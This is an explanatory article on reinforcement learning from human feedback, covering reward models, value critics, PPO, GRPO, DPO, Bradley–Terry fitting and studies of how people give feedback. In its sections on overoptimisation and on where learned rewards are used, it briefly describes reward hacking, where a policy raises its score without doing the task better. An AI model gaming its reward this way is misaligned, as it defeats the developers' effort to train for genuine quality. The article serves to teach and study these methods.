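# Reward models and critics trained on human preferences for optimising language models

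## What reward models and critics do in language model training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good a person would find the response. Developers train it on human judgements, most often choices between two responses to the same prompt. They then use its scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It suits tasks that are hard to specify but easy to judge. For example, most readers can pick the clearer of two explanations, but no one knows how to write a program that measures clarity. Many RLHF systems include a second network, the value critic, which takes a partly written response and predicts the score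 that the finished response will get.

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions. Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Supervised fine-tuning on example answers then teaches it to reply to a question instead of continuing the text. Both stages train the model to reproduce particular text, token by token. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the feedback in RLHF instead applies to the whole response, and it also shows the model which responses to avoid.

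### One training step

The language model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses, so sampling several times gives different answers.

Suppose the prompt is a request to explain opportunity cost, and the policy produces four responses. The reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 (invented numbers). The scale has no fixed zero, so a score means little by itself. The training program therefore compares each score with the policy's average score for this prompt, here 1.0. The difference, called the advantage, is +1.0 for the best response, 0 for the second and −0.5 for each of the other two. The program adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of the best response slightly more likely after this prompt and the tokens of the two weak responses slightly less likely. It then samples responses to new prompts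 from the changed policy and repeats the cycle, often for thousands of batches.

The reward model stands in for people throughout this loop because there are too many responses for people to grade. Human judgement entered earlier, when developers fitted the reward model. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 256 prompts for a single step of one stage of *Rufus-Air*, an openly documented training recipe from Amazon. All 4,096 responses had to be graded before the parameters could be updated again.

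### The objective and its gradient

Write x for the prompt, y for the response, and π_θ for the policy, where θ stands for all the network's parameters. Let π_ref be a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and r̂(x, y) the learned reward, meaning the reward model's score. Training tries to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

E denotes an average over prompts from the training set and responses sampled from the current policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probability to every response. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving. If a response has become twenty times as likely as it was under the reference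 model, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the program deducts about 0.3 from that response's score.

The penalty is used because r̂ only approximates the true reward r*, the quality that the human judgements are meant to reflect. A policy that drifts far enough can produce text that scores well but that people would dislike, a stage known as overoptimisation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a second reason for the penalty, which is to preserve the quality of the language.

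Maximising J runs into a technical obstacle. The policy emits discrete tokens at random, so there is no smooth path along which to trace a change in the score back to a change in the parameters. The policy gradient gets round this with one identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the average reward therefore becomes an average of (reward × gradient of log-probability), which a program can estimate from samples. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the result is

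∇J(θ) = E[ Σ A_t ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) ]

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. y_t is the token at position t, s_t is the prompt plus the response tokens before y_t, and ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t) is the direction in parameter space that makes y_t more likely. A_t is the advantage, a number whose sign and size determine whether to move along that direction or against it, and how far. This form includes the KL penalty in the reward used to compute A_t, but some implementations add it to the loss as a separate term instead.

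Using the advantage in place of the raw score reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average. The gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero under the policy, so subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the sampled token adds nothing in expectation. If every response to a prompt scored between 9 and 11, training on raw scores would raise the probability of whatever the policy sampled, and the better responses would gain probability relative to the others only over very many samples.

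The reward model therefore affects the policy only through the size and sign of a multiplier, which carries no information about why a response scored well.

### Two networks called "critic"

In reinforcement learning, "critic" traditionally means the value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. People who work on language models also use the term loosely for any network that evaluates text, including reward models. Lambert distinguishes value functions from reward models by what they predict and where their training targets come from.

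| | Reward model | Value critic |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt and complete response | Prompt and the response so far |
| Output | One score for the whole response | A prediction of the final reward at every token |
| Training target | Human comparisons of responses | Returns that the current policy actually obtained |
| While the policy trains | Usually frozen | Updated along with the policy |
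| Use | Supplies the reward | Supplies the baseline for the advantage |

The return in the table is the total reward from a given token to the end of the response, usually after the KL deductions. In ordinary RLHF, the value critic is trained on the reward model's scores, without any human labels. If the reward model overrates long answers, an accurate value critic will predict high returns for unfinished responses that are likely to become long. The value critic's accuracy is therefore not evidence that the reward model is right. The value critic is also specific to one policy, because the expected score of a half-written paragraph depends on which policy will finish it.

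Reward models and value critics are hard to tell apart by architecture. Both are usually language models with an added layer that outputs a number, and Lambert notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the convention of starting the value critic from the reward model's weights. A value critic can also be used without a reward model. When a program checks answers to mathematics problems, for example, the critic predicts the result of the check.

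### The main algorithms

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the algorithm behind the early RLHF language models. It uses a value critic to give each token its own advantage, and it limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. Let ρ_t be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximises the average of

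min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

where "clip" holds the ratio between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving any push once it has become 20 per cent more likely, and a token with a negative advantage stops once it has become 20 per cent less likely. If the policy has moved the wrong way, the correction applies in full. This lets the program take several gradient steps, commonly one to four, on the same responses. The price is memory, because PPO keeps four networks at work: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value critic.

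Two popular alternatives drop the value critic and compare responses to the same prompt with one another. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) uses the mean score of the other responses as each response's baseline. In the example above, the best response has a baseline of about 0.67 and an advantage of 1.33. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states that removing the value critic saves roughly half of training memory and compute. The drawback is that every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it was essential to the argument or filler.

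GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which can give small and large differences in reward the same advantage. This matters when rewards are noisy. Chang and colleagues calculated that in a group of sixteen, a single response that beats the rest by 0.1 gets an advantage of 3.75, the same as one that beats the rest by 1.0. They dropped the division when training a search agent whose answers a language model graded, and the version without it scored higher on held-out questions at every matched check.

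Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The system draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score, so it has to generate extra samples for every query. Rejection sampling moves the extra sampling into training by fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring responses.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), published in 2023, removes the separate reward network. It works on preference pairs, each a prompt with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and minimises

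−log σ( β log( π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the reference model. DPO aims at the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, but in its standard form it needs no sampling during training and no value critic. That simplicity made it the default for many open models in 2023 and 2024. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning has nonetheless kept winning out over simpler methods, while conceding that the advantage is hard to quantify.

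### From Atari to ChatGPT

The modern form of the method dates from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which did not involve language. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent playing Atari games and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward predictor learned from these choices while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. By the paper's estimate, 5,000 labels take about five hours of work, which costs about $36 at the US minimum wage.

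Researchers at OpenAI applied the idea to text in 2019. Their work established much of the vocabulary still in use, including the KL term. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) then applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in three steps: collecting comparisons from people, fitting a reward model to them, and optimising a policy against that model with PPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended this from one task to instructions in general, fine-tuning GPT-3 into InstructGPT. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's training used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

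### Where learned rewards are used now

Since late 2024, a large share of reinforcement learning on language models has not used a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs unit tests on code, and returns 1 or 0. The rest of the loop stays as described above. JetBrains' *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a reward model could only have added noise, because every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, without a neural reward model because its researchers found that one "may suffer from reward hacking" at large scale (quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). Reward hacking means that the policy raises its score without doing the task better.

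Training still relies on learned rewards where no automatic check exists, such as for tone, helpfulness, harmlessness, and the quality of a story or explanation. Even R1's training ended with a stage that mixed automatic checks with preference reward models. Chang and colleagues ordered their training stages by how easily a policy could game the reward. They put mathematics and code first, and RLHF against an open reward model with 8 billion parameters last, to shorten the time the policy spent optimising the most gameable reward.

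That final stage raised the model's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent, and on its creative writing prompts from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent. Another language model decides those wins, so the figures do not directly measure human approval. GLM-4.5-Air, the official release built on the same base model, still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3 per cent. The choice of prompts also mattered. With a more varied prompt set, the learned reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team excluded prompts with complex constraints because the reward model could not assess them reliably.

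For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output only a number with a generative reward model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This is a language model that evaluates responses against written criteria. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer jointly, using only a small set of human annotations. Training still relies on learned judgement, but much less of it comes directly from people. It is uncertain how far any of this holds for the largest closed models, since their developers have not released full details of their training.

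### Training on data that keeps changing

PPO, GRPO and RLOO are interactive, meaning that the policy generates the responses it learns from throughout training. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, which may not resemble what the model writes by the end of training. Chang and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's own responses. In practice, the responses in a batch often come from a slightly older version of the policy, because large systems generate text on some machines while updating parameters on others.

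Interaction also shifts the data as the policy learns. The reward model's training pairs came from earlier models, and each update can move the policy's output further from the kind of text that people compared. One remedy is to collect new human comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues designed their three steps to be repeated, with new comparisons drawn partly from the current policy, and Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes production systems in which developers keep revising the preference data and the reward model. The value critic also has to be updated as the policy changes, but each batch provides new targets at no extra labelling cost, whereas a new round of human comparisons takes money and time.

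## Fitting a reward function to human comparisons

Human comparisons produce choices between responses, but reinforcement learning requires a numerical score for each response. To get scores from these choices, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It estimates each contestant's strength from the results of paired contests, and people have long used it to rank sports teams.

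### From a choice to a loss

The model gives each response a positive strength p and sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). A response three times as strong as its rival wins 75 per cent of the time. Neural networks more naturally output numbers of either sign, so developers write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r̂). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r̂₁) leaves

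P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r̂₁ − r̂₂))) = σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂)

where σ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores.

Developers then look for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. If the choices are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so each preference pair contributes

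L = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response a score of 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of this choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.17. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, because the gap is still 0.8.

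The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(1 − σ(gap)) · ( ∇r̂(x, y⁺) − ∇r̂(x, y⁻) )

A gradient descent step therefore raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The weight in front is the probability the model gave to the rejected response being preferred, here 0.31.

| Gap (preferred minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the choice | Loss | Gradient weight | σ(1 − σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
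| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

### Which pairs teach the most

Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently barely change its parameters. Pairs that it confidently ranks wrongly get nearly the maximum weight in the update, so a mislabelled pair affects training most once the model has learned to rank it correctly.

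The last column of the table estimates how informative a comparison is likely to be before anyone has labelled it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a review for statisticians, derives this estimate from the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a parameter. A comparison contributes σ(1 − σ) multiplied by the square of the difference between the two responses' features, which are the numbers the network uses to represent them. The most informative pairs therefore have very different features but an uncertain winner. These conditions conflict, because the winner is usually easier to predict when the responses differ more. If the reward depended on a single feature, a comparison would be most informative at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the model predicts the winner with 92 per cent confidence.

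The two responses in a pair can also be too close in quality. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) sampled ten responses per prompt, ranked them with a gold model (a large reward model standing in for the true reward) and kept only the two in the middle of the ranking. Selecting responses with reward models trained on these pairs often brought no improvement. Randomly drawn pairs had similarly small gaps in quality on average, so ordinary data collection probably has the same problem.

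### What the model assumes about people

Sun and colleagues also set out the assumptions under which the formula holds. Every response has one fixed true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to the score of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution. A normal distribution instead gives the older Thurstone model, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve.

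On this account, the 31 per cent of people who would choose the other response in the example are noise around a single shared score. The formula is the same if each person wavers between the two responses, so the fitted score does not show whether people disagree with one another or each person's choices vary.

Bradley–Terry was also designed for contestants who meet many times. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a chatbot leaderboard on which 130 models had played about 1.7 million matches, far more than the roughly N log N comparisons needed to rank N contestants. A reward model's dataset typically has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, since each response appears once. That is too few to estimate a separate strength for every response. Reward modelling still works because the score is a function of the response's features, so a comparison between two responses also shifts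 the scores of similar ones, including responses that no one has compared.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change them. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a tax explanation is therefore no evidence that the poem answers its prompt better than the explanation answers its own. The trained network does output definite scores, but the constants in them depend on its starting weights and the way it generalises, not on the labels.

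Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not affect much of RLHF. Best-of-n sampling, RLOO and GRPO compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. In PPO, the value critic has to learn the constant as part of its baseline. The constant causes problems when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding every response that scores below zero.

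Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues tried this with 40,000 labelled pairs and got better reward models than from the usual same-prompt pairs, most clearly where responses to the same prompt were similar. Their explanation is that responses to different prompts differ more in quality, so the labels are more often right. However, the labels came from gold models, whereas a person would have to judge whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation. And if the gold model was trained only on same-prompt pairs, its labels across prompts would depend partly on arbitrary constants.

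The labels determine the scale of the scores. A gap of 1 between two responses means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring one is preferred, so more consistent annotators produce larger gaps. The scale affects training because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL penalty β.

### Rankings, ratings, ties and margins

Some annotators rank several responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on:

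P(ranking) = Π_k exp(r̂_k) / ( exp(r̂_k) + exp(r̂_{k+1}) + … + exp(r̂_K) )

where r̂_k is the score of the response in place k and K is the number of responses. With scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the first response comes top with probability 0.57 and the second then beats the third with probability 0.60, so the full ranking has probability 0.34. With two responses the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

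The alternative is to split each ranking into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that both methods converge on the correct reward function if the Plackett–Luce model holds. With enough data, the full-ranking fit is more precise because splitting treats overlapping pairs as independent judgements. Lambert cites the Starling models as an early use of the full-ranking loss.

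When annotators give each response a rating s, the simplest method is regression, which minimises

( r̂(x, y) − s )²

Ratings fix the constant that comparisons leave open, since in principle a 4 means the same on every prompt. But squared error assumes that one rater's 4 equals another's and that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5. Ordinal models avoid the second assumption by learning a cut-off τ_k for each level k and setting the probability of a rating of k or lower to σ(τ_k − r̂). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) connects ordinal models to pairwise ones by starting from a general probabilistic model of reward and recovering Bradley–Terry as a special case.

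Lambert notes that most developers reduce ratings to a winner and a loser. Methods that keep the ratings often still use the pairwise loss. For example, *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings for qualities such as honesty and harmlessness to train the model to estimate how much each quality matters for a given prompt, but fits the final score with Bradley–Terry.

Ties need a decision, because the basic model has no outcome for them. Developers can drop them, or count each as half a win for either side, which makes the loss smallest when the scores are equal. A fuller treatment adds a threshold η ≥ 0:

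P(y₁ wins) = σ(r̂₁ − r̂₂ − η),  P(y₂ wins) = σ(r̂₂ − r̂₁ − η),  P(tie) = the remainder

For scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5, the three probabilities are 57, 21 and 21 per cent.

Margins use information about how strongly a person preferred the winner. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin m from the gap:

L = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) − m )

In Lambert's example, the winner is rated 5 and the loser 2, so the margin m is 3. With scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the margin raises the gradient weight from 0.31 to 0.90, and the weight stays substantial until the gap between the scores passes 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that its benefit shrank as training scaled up.

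### Preferences that go round in a circle

No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A group can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts that people will split evenly on every pair, when they actually split two to one.

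A pairwise preference model can represent the cycle because it takes both responses as input:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( g(x, y₁, y₂) ),  with g(x, y₁, y₂) = −g(x, y₂, y₁)

The condition on g ensures that swapping the responses swaps the prediction. The price is that a response no longer has a score of its own for the policy to maximise. One solution, which Liu, Shi and Sun trace to work by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, is to reward a response for how often it beats responses from the reference model:

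reward(y) = E[ Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) ],  with y′ sampled from π_ref

Here Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), and Bradley–Terry holds, the best policy is the one that ordinary RLHF and DPO aim for. If Ψ is the identity, the policy maximises its win rate, and the two objectives can favour different responses even when preferences contain no cycles. The log-odds reward rises far more when the win probability goes from 98 to 99 per cent than when it goes from 50 to 51. Computing either reward requires comparing a response with several sampled opponents, whereas an ordinary reward model needs one pass per response.

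### Overfitting and the one-epoch rule

Reward models overfit easily because widening the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss on a single pair. If 70 per cent of people would prefer the first of two responses, the correct gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The dataset usually has only one label for the pair, most likely in favour of the first response. If training widens the gap to 4, the loss on that label falls from 0.36 to 0.02, but the expected loss on a new person's choice doubles from 0.61 to 1.22. Ranking accuracy stays the same because the order of the responses has not changed, but the inflated scores weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward during policy training.

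A network with billions of parameters can memorise tens of thousands of labels if it is trained on them repeatedly. Lambert says the most common practice is therefore to train for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data. He offers no experiment to support this, and the right number of epochs surely depends on dataset size and learning rate.

A reward model can overfit within one epoch when the same response appears in several training pairs. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine responses make 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs across the dataset, each response in a set of nine was used in eight separate updates per epoch, and the reward model overfitted. OpenAI instead put all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses. The averaging also gave each prompt equal weight, regardless of how many responses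 it had.

### How fast the fit improves with data

Zhu and colleagues analysed a simplified reward model, r̂(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), in which φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features and training chooses only the weights θ. In a language model, φ would be the output of the last layer but one, frozen after pre-training. They assume that people really choose according to Bradley–Terry with some true weights θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood fit from n comparisons then satisfies

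‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

C is a constant, B limits the size of the weights, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the formula well behaved. γ is a lower limit on σ(1 − σ), the quantity in the last column of the table, so the guarantee weakens when the data may include lopsided pairs. Apart from the small λ term, the error is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The error grows with the number of features, which is 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

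Σ, the subscript on the left, is the average of the squared differences in features between the responses that people compared. The formula therefore gives little weight to errors in directions in which those responses rarely differed, so the guarantee covers comparisons like those in the dataset.

Real reward models are not linear in fixed features. Sun and colleagues proved a convergence result for neural networks that take a response's embedding (a list of d numbers representing its content) as input. With n comparisons, their bound shrinks roughly as n to the power −k/(k + d), where k reflects how smooth the true reward is and how rare lopsided pairs are. With d = 4,096 and k = 4, the exponent is about −0.001, so doubling the data would reduce this factor by less than 0.1%. The theorem shows that the fit eventually converges, but it cannot explain why reward models work with only tens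 of thousands of comparisons. That probably depends on pre-trained features that make the reward much simpler than the theorem assumes.

### How a good fit can still produce a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues constructed a case in which the fit satisfies their guarantee and the resulting policy fails anyway. There are four possible responses, with these true rewards:

| Response | Features | True reward |
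|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the dataset's n comparisons, all but one are between a₁ and a₂, and the remaining one is between a₂ and a₃. Because a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, the many comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of its weight. The estimated weight on the first feature, whose true value is −1, depends entirely on the single comparison between a₂ and a₃. Under Bradley–Terry, there is a 27 per cent chance that the person making that comparison prefers the worse response, a₂. When that happens, the fitted weight is positive, a₁ and a₂ appear to be the good responses, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring response loses at least 1.0 compared with choosing a₄.

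Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. With a million comparisons, 999,999 would still be between a₁ and a₂. The measured error of the fit goes to zero because the weighting by Σ nearly ignores the first feature, but the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in this example, the loss of a policy that discounts responses with little comparison data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

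The example is deliberately extreme, and no KL penalty keeps its policy near the data. Still, policy training tends to create the same conditions as the policy drifts away from the text that people compared. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that low average error on the training pairs is then weak evidence that the reward model is accurate on the optimised policy's responses, since training favours responses that the reward model overrates.

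Their review also covers how to estimate the uncertainty in the scores. In the linear model, the estimated weights follow a normal distribution around the true ones when n is large, which gives confidence intervals for the difference in reward between two responses. In the example, the interval for a₂ against a₃ would be enormous, so developers could see the problem before training started. However, these intervals assume that the model is correct. Liu, Shi and Sun regard finding valid intervals as largely an open problem when annotators differ, when developers choose new comparisons based on earlier ones, and when a policy keeps generating new responses.

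### Whether the ordering is enough

Sun and colleagues question whether developers need Bradley–Terry at all. Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring response, so any reward model that puts responses in the right order will do, whether or not its gaps predict how often people agree. They therefore tested an ordinary classifier, which takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison:

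L = −log σ( f(x, y⁺) ) − log σ( −f(x, y⁻) )

The output f then serves as the reward. It estimates how likely a response is to be preferred to a typical alternative. Developers can fit f with standard tools, including decision trees.

They ran more than 12,000 experiments with six language models, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Gold models supplied the labels, with error rates from 5 to 38 per cent. Each reward model chose the best of 500 responses, and the gold model scored the choice. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as label errors increased, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. All the reward models were small and trained on fixed embeddings, so the result may not carry over to reward models that train the whole network.

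It also does not carry over automatically to reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps matters. In the earlier opportunity-cost example, scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 gave advantages of +1.0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing each score with its exponential keeps the order but changes the advantages to about +4.0, −0.6, −1.7 and −1.7. Training would now push down the probability of the second response, which previously had an advantage of zero. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-n partly because running PPO for every set-up would have taken too much computation, so their experiments do not show which loss gives the better policy under PPO or GRPO. Bradley–Terry at least gives the gaps a definite meaning, as log-odds of human choice, but the theory does not show that a policy should maximise average log-odds.

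## What human judgements measure and how reliable they are

The loss functions in the previous section treat each choice as a noisy measurement of how good a response is. But people may be judging something slightly different, such as whether a response improves on what the model usually writes. Most experiments on this question use small control tasks instead of language models, because researchers can set the true reward in these tasks and compare it with people's feedback.

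### Feedback that depends on the learner

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route without crossing green ones. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from punishment (−50) to reward (50).

The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw a passable dog that took a detour around them, and some saw a good dog. In the third round, every dog took the passable route. Trainers who had seen the bad dog gave the first step of that round an average of +9.8, those who had seen the passable dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8.

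This pattern resembles the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the expected return from situation s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the learner first takes action a and then follows that policy. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 1 and 2. The second action's advantage, Q − V, is about +1 while the learner nearly always takes the first action, and about −1 once it nearly always takes the third. The formula also fits the observation that trainers give less praise as a learner improves, since an action the learner already always takes has an advantage of zero.

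MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). COACH puts the person's feedback f in place of the advantage in the policy gradient, so it needs neither a critic nor a reward model:

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

Here α sets the size of the step. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With an older method, TAMER, the robot learned only the three simplest. TAMER treats feedback as a fixed target for each action, so a weak reward can undo the effect of earlier, stronger ones. In one test, the robot had learned to stay still after many rapid rewards, but it drove off when the trainer then gave it a single reward for staying still.

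Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can settle on the wrong policy in tasks where later rewards count for less, because it ignores the discount factor. They proved that a corrected version converges whether the feedback is the immediate reward, the advantage, or a signal of whether the action was the one the trainer wanted. The flaw matters less for language models, since RLHF usually does not discount rewards.

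If people rate chatbots the way they rated the dogs in MacGlashan and colleagues' study, a thumbs-up from last year may mean only that the response was good by last year's standards. Pairwise comparisons are less affected because both responses answer the same prompt, so the baseline V cancels when one advantage is subtracted from the other. That study did not cover language models, so it is unclear how much ratings of text drift in this way.

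### Judging a decision against the best alternative

When people compare short segments of a task, most methods assume that they prefer the one with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample with two cars in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet, while the other avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first has the higher partial return because it has not lost any reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving.

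Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge by regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [ V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t, a_t) ]

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ( regret₂ − regret₁ )

The asterisks mean that later actions follow the best possible policy. Each term is zero for an optimal action and positive for a mistake, so regret is the negative sum of the advantages under the best policy.

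To test the model, the researchers taught people a delivery game on a grid, with rewards in dollars, and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. On held-out choices, the regret model had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. The regret model assigned the choices people made an average probability of about 57 per cent (a geometric mean), compared with 54 per cent for partial return. The regret model predicts these choices better than partial return does, but neither predicts them well.

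The partial return and regret models also differ in what they can recover from data. If a game deducts one point per step, the best policy reaches the goal quickly, but if it adds one point per step, the best policy never finishes. Partial return predicts the same choices between segments of equal length in both games, so it could not distinguish the games even with unlimited data of that kind. Regret predicts different choices because the best decisions differ between the games.

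### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what happens if people's judgements reflect regret but developers fit them with the usual partial-return model. The fitted function then approximates the advantage under the best policy, but the developers use it as a reward.

This mistake is harmless if the fit is perfect. In every situation, the best action under the true reward then scores 0 and all others score less, so a policy maximises its total score by always taking the best action. Learning is also faster, because each action's score already reflects its long-term consequences.

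In practice, the fitted function has errors, and comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine whether a constant has been added to every score. If the best actions score +0.5 instead of 0, a policy can collect unlimited reward by going round in circles without finishing. If they score −0.5, the policy will try to finish as soon as possible, even in a task that it should continue. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared using the fitted function as a reward with taking its highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them the bias towards or against finishing correctly predicted which method did better. Adding examples of what happens after a task ends, with zero reward, reduced the error but did not remove it.

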